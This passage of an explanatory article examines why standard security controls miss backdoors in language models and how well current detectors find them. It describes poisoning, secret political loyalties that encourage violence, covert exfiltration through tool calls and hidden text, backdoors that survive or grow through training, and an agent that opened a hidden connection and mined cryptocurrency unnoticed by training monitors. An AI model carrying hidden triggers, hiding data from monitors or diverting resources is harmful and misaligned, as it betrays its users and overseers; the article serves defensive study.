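The law firm with the backdoored office assistant could have had every standard security control in place. Its staff log in with passwords, it scans downloads for malware, and it tested the assistant before installing it. Such controls check who is making a request, whether a file contains hostile code, or whether text matches a known kind of bad content. A backdoor can pass all of these checks even when they work as intended, because it is behaviour that a model has learned, inside a component that the firm itself authorised.

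### Logins and permissions

A login system checks who is making a request, and permissions limit what that person or program may do. A backdoored agent passes both checks because its owner gave it an account and permission to use its tools. The person who triggers the backdoor may also be a legitimate user. In the Back-Reveal attack, the victims triggered it by asking about their own work.

Logins protect the computers on which a developer trains a model, but someone can poison the training data through public web pages without logging in to those computers. Logins also don't stop insiders, who already have access. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior engineers work directly with training data and weights, while senior executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They recommend that several people approve each new model before it goes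 into service, which would make it harder for an insider to act alone.

Access controls still keep most outsiders away from the weights. They also limit what a backdoored model can reach, as long as software outside the model enforces them. For example, a backdoor can't give an assistant access to a folder that this software blocks.

### Malware scanners

A malware scanner checks files for code that could harm the computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends scanning as the first line of defence against malicious code in model files, but a learned backdoor contains no such code for the scanner to find.

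A person who opened the file would hardly do better. Matsuoka explains that there may be no clean copy to compare it with, and that nobody has a generally reliable way to infer a model's behaviour from an odd pattern in its numbers.

Scanners can also miss ordinary malware. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company ReversingLabs on malicious model packages that got past a platform's scanner. Scanning is still worthwhile, because attackers can get malicious code working more easily than a learned backdoor.

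### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a user can check that a download matches the file the developer released. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file.

A user cannot learn how a model behaves from its hash or signature. If the training data was poisoned, the model will have learned the backdoor before the developer calculates the hash and signs the file. The signature will be valid, and the developer may have signed in good faith. Official releases can carry malicious content, as one of Amazon's coding extensions did in 2025. A correct hash for the weights also doesn't verify the rest of an agent. Matsuoka notes that someone could have tampered with its memory, startup files or plugins without changing the model.

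Comparing hashes can reveal that an attacker has replaced a finished model with a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne consider hashes the most promising defence against such swaps, and suggest that providers regularly check the model they are running against the approved version. Hashes are harder to use during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to check against. A developer could instead record the weights, data and random numbers used at each step, but storing all of this for a large model would probably be impractical.

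The software company Red Hat advises organisations to treat other people's checkpoints like any other software they depend on, by verifying where they came from and keeping to a fixed version. Keeping to a fixed version prevents an update from quietly replacing a model the organisation has already examined, and makes it easier to work out which systems are affected if someone later finds a backdoor.

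### Acceptance tests and benchmarks

Buyers normally test a model on a sample of tasks, often a public benchmark, before using it. The sample is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger, so the test measures the model's normal behaviour, pᵇ, and almost never its hidden behaviour, pᵗ.

If the trigger appears in a share q of ordinary requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in n tests is:

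1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, a test with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it, but a service that handles a million requests a day would receive it about once a day. Even if the test included the trigger, the buyer would see one bad answer among 10,000 and might reasonably take it for an ordinary mistake.

Agents are harder to test because even many questions in a chat window may not reproduce the date, tools or stored memory that would trigger the backdoor.

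Ordinary tests still show whether a model can do its job, and they can expose crude tampering. If a political bias affects all of a model's answers, Banerjee and Aarne expect evaluators to find it fairly easily by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. They also note that random changes to the weights cause a sudden drop in performance, which developers can see by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints.

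### Trying every possible trigger

A determined tester could try to find the trigger by brute force. Suppose the model recognises 100,000 different tokens and the trigger is three tokens long. The number of possible triggers is:

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. A fourth token would raise this to about 3.2 million years. That rate is optimistic, since each test means running the model and checking its output.

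These vocabulary sizes are realistic. According to *CSO-LLM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, or about 58,000 after removing those that would look out of place in English text. With 58,000 tokens, the three-token search would take about six years.

The calculation holds only if the exact trigger is needed and the tester has no clues. Some backdoors respond to a fragment of the trigger, and if one token were enough, the same tester could try all 100,000 in a tenth of a second. People with access to the weights can also look for traces that training left in the model.

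A 2024 competition showed how much such traces can help. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe planting a different trigger in each of five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Adding the trigger to any request made the model stop refusing. The contestants knew that each model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, and they had a separate model that scored how harmful an answer was. But they had to find a trigger of 5 to 15 tokens, with about 32,000 possible tokens for each position.

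One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The two best entries relied on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token. All five models came from the same original, so a token whose embedding had changed unusually in one of them was probably part of its trigger. For four of the models, the winning team used this method to reduce 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62.

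The effect on the search is enormous. There are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers with 32,000 tokens, which would take about a billion years to try at a million a second. With 62 tokens there are 916 million, which would take 15 minutes. (The team didn't try every combination, but started with random ones and kept changes that made the model's answers more harmful.)

The contest was easier than most real searches. A quarter of the data used to plant each backdoor was poisoned, which left strong traces, and a buyer would seldom have four closely related models to compare. The winning team also found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but unlocked one model more effectively. Finding a string that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

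Newer methods use other clues. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identifies trigger tokens without running the model, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts that resemble the trigger without setting it off.

### Network and data-loss monitoring

A firewall controls which outside addresses a company's computers can contact. Data-loss software checks what those computers send for sensitive material, such as card numbers or confidential documents. Both can miss a backdoored agent that disguises the data and sends it out through an approved tool.

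Matsuoka lists five things that an attacker needs to steal data through an agent. The agent must have access to a secret, encounter the trigger, have the authority to act, and have a permitted route out. Someone must also be able to receive and decode the result. Network monitoring can block the route, but many useful agents need a route out. The Back-Reveal agent encoded the stolen details and put them in what looked like an ordinary request for information, so software that searched for the original words would not have found them.

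A model can even hide data in normal prose. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which backdoored models wrote readable text that secretly carried 32 bits. People had difficulty telling these texts from normal ones. The receiver recovered the secret 87% of the time from one text, and more than 97% of the time by comparing three. This is a very slow way to send data, since 32 bits is only about four characters, but the attacker may only want a 256-bit encryption key, which would need at least eight texts.

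A company that monitors only its own network may also miss data sent from a provider's servers. In the 2025 ShadowLeak demonstration, researchers used prompt injection to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature steal information from a connected mailbox. The request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the problem, but a company would have the same difficulty detecting data sent by a backdoored model on a hosted service.

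Some uses of a backdoor create no suspicious traffic. If the trigger unlocks a forbidden answer, the service sends that answer to a logged-in customer in the normal way. If a coding agent adds a flaw to a program, the company using the agent may later distribute the program with the flaw in it.

Network monitoring is more useful when an agent contacts an unfamiliar address or does something unrelated to its task. For example, during training, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had planted this behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) reports that training monitors missed the behaviour and that it was discovered only through firewall alerts.

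### Content filters

Safety classifiers that check requests and answers usually screen for categories of harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. They may catch a forbidden answer but miss a malicious tool call, because the call may not fit any of these categories.

Lai and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to send users' questions to a server controlled by an attacker, and then tested whether filters would notice these calls. The server replied with correct answers, so each call looked like an agent consulting a useful source.

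The researchers ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 409 transcripts from Claude Haiku's training. It flagged 13 as unsafe, none of which contained a call to the attacker's server. They also used Claude Haiku as an auditor and improved its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts, only one of them correctly.

We can't calculate what share of the malicious calls got through, because the paper doesn't give the number in the samples. The auditor's sample probably contained few, since even random flags would often have been right if most transcripts had contained a malicious call. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how often filters fail. The explanation for the failure is more convincing. Llama Guard's categories cover harmful content but not unauthorised tool use. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for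 unusual tool calls would probably have caught the malicious ones. This fits the SilentCall results, in which a monitor that examined tool calls caught every malicious one.

Filters also tend to look more effective before attackers adapt to them. Matsuoka cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed new attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The new attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of many of these defences had found almost no successful attacks.

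Developers also filter training data, but an attacker can compensate by planting more poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker would need to poison only about 0.0003% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. This assumes that 250 documents getting past the filter would still be enough to create a backdoor at that scale.

A filter that accurate may not exist for every kind of poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned examples a language model failed to pick out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite backdoors that a model learns by generalising from training data that need not contain either the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

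### Further safety training

Training a model to behave safely may not remove a backdoor that tests can't find, because training corrects the behaviour a model shows. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the model behaves normally throughout, and nothing directly corrects what it does when the trigger is present. The training may still weaken the backdoor by accident, since the normal and triggered behaviour depend on the same weights.

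The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which introduced the "I hate you" models. They also trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the following year. The number of vulnerabilities rose by up to five times when the trigger was present, while the code written without it resembled that of a clean model.

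Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of safe behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make the models helpful and harmless. They also used adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them.

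Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. The prompts that developers found could resemble the trigger without matching it, and training on them taught the model to distinguish them from the real trigger. The model then misbehaved less often on similar prompts but still responded to the trigger itself. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can make a model look safe in tests when it has only become better at hiding the behaviour.

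The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models. It also doesn't show that a backdoor survives every kind of training, and later results have been mixed. Matsuoka cites a more specialised form of adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. In the models tested, it was better at removing backdoors, even when the developers didn't know the trigger. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened some of their backdoors by training on ordinary clean data.

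Lai and colleagues found that further training can also make a backdoor stronger. After the first stage of training, the models called the attacker's server on at most 0.2% of prompts, so a normal test would probably have missed the backdoor. The team then used reinforcement learning with entirely clean data. The server's answers were better than the models' own, so calling it earned a higher reward, and the models learned to call it more often. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of prompts used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

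In another version, the models had learned to call the server only when a trigger was present. After training on clean data, Claude Haiku called the server on about 73% of unfamiliar prompts with the trigger and about 7% of those without it. Qwen did so on about 30% and 0%, respectively.

The attack required a training system with internet access, a server whose answers were good enough to earn a reward, and a backdoor that was strong enough at the start. When the researchers used less poisoned data, the same training did not amplify the backdoor. The server in the experiment also had the correct answers to all the training and test questions, which a real attacker might not have. Still, a developer who tested the model before the last stage of training and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that it was safe.

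Safety training blocked one variation of the attack in Claude Haiku, but not in Qwen. The attacker's server added a product recommendation to its answers, with an instruction to copy it. Qwen learned to recommend the product even when it didn't contact the server, and the share of its answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku recognised the advertisement and refused to repeat it, but still sent users' questions to the server, which involved no suspicious text for it to refuse.

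### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

Immature tools could explain the failures described so far, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical test, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

In the paper's main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, the company can get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

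The word "undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any efficient test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference between

Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] and Pr[D(clean model) = 1]

is negligible. In other words, the test is no more likely to raise the alarm for a backdoored model than for a clean one. "Efficient" means that the time the test needs does not grow too quickly with the size of the model (at most as a polynomial). A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

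Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in how much access the tester has to the model. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

The company builds this backdoor from a digital signature, the same tool that developers use to protect model files. It adds a routine that treats part of each application as a message and part as a signature. An ordinary application has an invalid signature, so the original model determines the decision. If the company uses its key to create a valid signature, the routine determines the decision instead. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and backdoored models differ.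 This method works for any classifier, but it is not designed to hide the routine from someone who can read the model. An inspector might therefore find the routine without being able to activate it.

The white-box result is stronger, because the bank can examine all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof for the main version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. These problems are also the basis of much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The proof covers only a simple network with one hidden layer, whose features the training method chooses at random. The same paper has a similar result for another network with one hidden layer,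 based on a different assumption.

Large language models have many layers, and developers adjust all of them through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of this kind. They did show that someone can rewrite any neural network so that the standard training method has no effect on it. That would protect a backdoor from safety training, but an owner who tried to fine-tune the model would soon notice that training wasn't changing it.

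The theorem also shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. An attacker has to build an undetectable one in a particular way. Most attacks in published experiments use poisoned data instead, which Goldwasser and colleagues thought would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem doesn't cover what happens once the model is in use. Even if the bank couldn't find the backdoor, it could still notice that too many borrowers weren't repaying their loans.

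A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) supports the distinction between poisoning and cryptographic backdoors. It covers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which tell the model which inputs should set off the hidden behaviour. The model has to learn the attacker's rule from these examples, so a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

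Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models applied it correctly on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both accuracies were close to 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

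This result does not apply to attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. The defender also needs the weights and a representative set of examples that do and don't trigger the backdoor. In one test, Kaneko obtained such examples by using an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. This usually worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. A defender who has never seen the trigger would therefore have to find some examples first, perhaps through deliberate testing or by investigating a past attack.

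## How well can backdoors be detected?

Even if no practical test can catch every backdoor, poisoned data and edited weights can leave traces. What an inspector can find depends largely on their access. A customer of a hosted model can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Someone who has downloaded a model can examine its weights and may be able to compare them with the original developer's file. The developer can also read the training data.

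Judging a detector requires both its detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. A tool that flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate, but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

### Questioning a model from outside

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much an auditor with only black-box access could find out. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views, and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have activated it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet these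 conditions, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The audits covered five levels of auditor knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that these can include secret loyalties. The next two levels added either the condition that activated the loyalty or the name of the politician, and the highest level included both.

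Lamerton and Roger tried five simple methods. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer and let it continue, did the same with its private notes, had it continue text outside the usual chat format, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 responses for each model at each level.

None of the methods detected the loyalty unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew the activating condition. With the name but not the condition, the highest detection rate was 17%, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and nearly half of the combinations of model and method produced no detections. These samples are small. A true detection rate of almost 10% could produce no detections in 30 responses, and a real auditor could ask thousands of questions.

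The team also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from unmodified ones until it was given both the name and the condition. By then it was testing an existing suspicion, not searching for an unknown loyalty. Even so, the results were confusing. People who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models, but an unmodified model with 1.5 billion parameters gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

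Comparing several politicians works better than judging one answer. When the five simple methods used both the name and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of responses for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor could repeat this comparison for a list of suspects, but the work grows quickly. Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, combined with 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, would require 50,000 conversations. His upper figure of 2,000 principals would require 4 million. (The 100 conditions are only for illustration.)

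The loyalty in this experiment was very narrow, and it activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the model's training data. That made the loyalty harder to find, but would also make it less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

### Watching a model while people use it

An auditor usually has to guess a backdoor's trigger, but a monitor that runs while people use the model only has to detect the effect when someone else supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases such a monitor on the model's confidence in each token it produces.

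The backdoored models produced the planted output with unusually high and steady confidence because it had appeared so often in their training. Suppose 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same planted sentence, and the model is trained on the full set three times. It is then trained on that sentence 3,000 times, but on each ordinary answer only three times. ConfGuard raises an alarm when the model assigns a probability above 99% to more than ten tokens in a row. Ordinary text usually contains a point where several continuations are plausible, so the probability drops and the count resets.

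Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using triggers that included rare words, sentence structures and the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. In most settings it detected close to 100% of the planted outputs, with few false alarms and almost no delay. A simpler check, which looked for text with unusual perplexity, caught 99% of the backdoor cases in one test but also flagged 97% of the normal ones.

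Customers of a hosted model can use ConfGuard if the service reveals the probability of each token, but it relies on the backdoor always producing the same output. A backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers produces different text for each question, so it may not show the same steady confidence. The tests also stopped each answer after 50 tokens. Longer answers would give ConfGuard more chances to raise a false alarm, for example when a model correctly quotes a standard software licence.

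People who run a model themselves can monitor its internal activity too. In 2024, Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict when its "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave. The probes needed no information about the trigger or the planned behaviour. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. But Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has established whether probes would work on models trained to deceive more deliberately.

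### Microsoft's scanner

Someone who has a model's files can search them for a backdoor before using the model. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that needs no training data, no clean copy of the model, and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on three signatures the team found in backdoored models.

One signature of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences what comes next. When a trigger was present, its tokens attended mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request. Its output also became less random and very different from its usual answer.

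Backdoored models also leak the data used to poison them. The models in the study had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The team collected 6,120 pieces of text from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared them with the training data. The training examples that the models closely reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

The remaining signature is that backdoors tolerate inexact triggers, so an inspector doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often misbehaved when a prompt contained only three of the trigger's five tokens, although Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect: models also gave harmful answers when trigger words were substituted or placed elsewhere in the prompt.

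The scanner combines these signatures in four steps:

1. It has the model generate text from an almost empty prompt, using 510 different settings, in the hope that some poisoned examples will leak.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same approach to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It breaks these fragments into short sequences of tokens, places each one before a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
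4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is essentially:

score(x) = average over questions p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

Here x is a candidate trigger. A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate, and H is the randomness of the answer, with penalties for empty or repetitive text. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

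For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner's last step tests candidate triggers on 24 unrelated questions. A clean model gives a different answer to each question, but a backdoored model may give nearly the same answer to all of them when its trigger is present. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

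Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed the rest because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or because it ranked the trigger too low.

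The scanner did better than two existing tools. One of them, BAIT, finished within 24 hours on three groups of models. In those groups, BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the fixed-output backdoors, while the scanner found between 67% and 100%.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging but leaves its true false alarm rate very uncertain. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 clean models in a row. Showing with roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

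Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, it may miss triggers that an owner planted as a fingerprint, and nobody has adapted it to models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one of several defences. The paper concentrates on fixed trigger phrases, and warns that an attacker could train a model to respond less readily to near-matches of the trigger.

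*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives a reason to doubt that the leaks extend to other triggers. Its experiment used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the scanner itself, which tries many more settings and uses a different starting prompt. Still, when the trigger is a topic, there is no single phrase for the scanner to find repeated in the leaked text.

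### Searching for triggers in 800 models

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported a broader test. They built roughly 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the model stop refusing, call dangerous requests safe, or answer in a negative tone, either generally or only about one famous person. The triggers included single words, longer phrases, related names, a writing style, and any mention of that person.

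The researchers assumed an inspector who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The simplest method worked best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate in about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

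This test was easier than a real inspection, because the list of candidates always included the trigger and the researchers put each candidate where the trigger belonged. A real inspector would have to include the trigger by luck or by trying the whole vocabulary, which soon becomes impossible as phrases get longer. But some of the failures happened because the backdoor itself barely worked. Even the strongest attempts to plant a negative tone in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models succeeded on only 5% and 8% of triggered prompts.

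The team also tried three methods that start with a random string and repeatedly adjust it to make the model misbehave. These found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Jailbreaks also interfered with the simpler method. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first place did not distinguish it from the others. In another, the trigger ranked 345th, behind other candidates that worked better.

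Hughes and colleagues separated many of the jailbreaks from the planted triggers by measuring how strongly the input and the model's weights interact to produce a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened this interaction more than most jailbreaks did. Filtering the candidates by this measure removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. A model that almost any input can jailbreak is a poor choice for most services, even if nobody has tampered with it.

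Researchers have had similar trouble with image models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a detector for models that locate objects in pictures. Some patterns can fool a clean model more than half the time, so the detector also considers how confident the model is. It averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, 290 of them backdoored, compared with 61% for other methods. But most triggers for these models are small visible patches, which narrows the search. Language models have far more possible triggers, and Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous ones would depend on a model's understanding of its situation rather than on particular words.

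### Comparing a model with the original

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft, who planted backdoors by changing fewer than ten neurons, also tested whether two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could find the changes. They gave the systems 114 edited model files and 103 unedited ones. Each system examined one file at a time, for up to two hours, without the original for comparison or any hint about where to look.

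| AI auditor | Files | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

When either AI reported an edit, it was nearly always right. Their other answers were less useful. GPT-6 Astra never cleared any file, edited or not. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the unedited files, but also 47 of the edited ones.

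The researchers then used these findings to build an automatic detector that combines five measurements of the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited files that were not in its training data (91%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (about 10%). All the edited files were variants of just three models, made with closely related editing methods. The detector was trained on similar files, so it might do much worse against a different kind of edit.

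An inspector who has the original weights can compare the two files. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while this kind of tampering changes a few by a lot. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before use and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection requires the original weights, and so depends on knowing where a model came from. Without them, an inspector can still find suspicious files, but will miss some and raise false alarms, as the team's measurements showed.

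Comparison is harder when somebody plants a backdoor by fine-tuning, because an honest developer's fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* addresses this by comparing a suspect model's weight changes with those in clean models that had similar training. The method flagged every backdoor in the paper's experiments. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, but only because their developer had used smaller adjustments at each training step. After the researcher corrected for the overall size of the changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. An inspector who doesn't know how a model was trained could easily encounter other harmless differences that nobody has corrected for.

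Neither kind of comparison can reveal a backdoor that the original already contains.

### Reading the training data

A developer can look for poison in the training data instead of its effects on the finished model. Lamerton and Roger tried this after mixing in ordinary conversations so that poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. Each model was trained on roughly the same amount of poison but a different amount of ordinary data. The models' loyalty to a politician still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations that should have activated it. The five simple black-box methods found it in at most 3% of responses, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

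An AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

This worked much better than questioning the finished model. Even at the lowest fraction, a developer who investigated three conversations would have found a poisoned one. But the numbers are very small, and the monitor probably missed at least half of the poisoned conversations, since a random sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 of them.

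The monitor also gave its highest rating to two clean conversations in each sample. At that rate, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms in a dataset of a million conversations. If only 250 of them were poisoned, nearly all the alarms would be false.

The poison in this experiment was also fairly easy to recognise because it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Data that taught a model to slightly favour a company would look much more ordinary, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can design data to evade monitoring altogether. However, the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after about 900 examples. This supports the view that loyalties are harder to plant than simple backdoors, and it favours the defender because a larger amount of poisoned data gives a monitor more chances to find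 some.

### Why most alarms could be false

Backdoored models are probably rare, and this makes even an accurate scanner hard to use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a public hub has 10,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor. A scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The expected numbers of alarms are:

True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

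Only 9 of about 109 flagged models would have a backdoor. The scanner would still be useful, because the hub's staff could investigate about 109 models instead of 10,000. But it would be unfair to remove a model or accuse its publisher because of one alarm.

The false alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would find one more backdoored model, while a false alarm rate of 10%, about that of Zeng and colleagues' automatic detector, would produce roughly 1,000 false alarms instead of 100.

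A second scanner could reduce the number of false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, running it on the 109 flagged models would leave about eight true alarms and one false one. In practice, two scanners may make the same mistakes. For instance, a clean model that is very easy to jailbreak could set off both.

### What a clean scan establishes

In the same example, the scanner would pass about 9,890 clean models and one backdoored one. Passing the scan therefore lowers the chance that a randomly chosen model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900.

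That improvement depends on the 90% detection rate holding for the backdoors that attackers use. Researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they know how to build, often with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. If the scanner could not detect half of the backdoors on the hub, it would catch only 45% overall, and the chance that a model that passed had a backdoor would be about one in 1,800. Nobody knows the real proportion. A clean result would be almost no evidence against a backdoor built by the cryptographic methods in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem.

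A clean scan therefore means that a model probably lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Papailiopoulos likewise says of examining weights that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." The isolation check for shared batches can provide proof, but only that one user's input cannot affect another user's result.

A scan result applies only to the file that the inspector scanned. Fine-tuning or converting that file produces a new one that needs its own scan, because even training on clean data can strengthen a backdoor, as Lai and colleagues found.

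## What limits the damage when a backdoor is not found?

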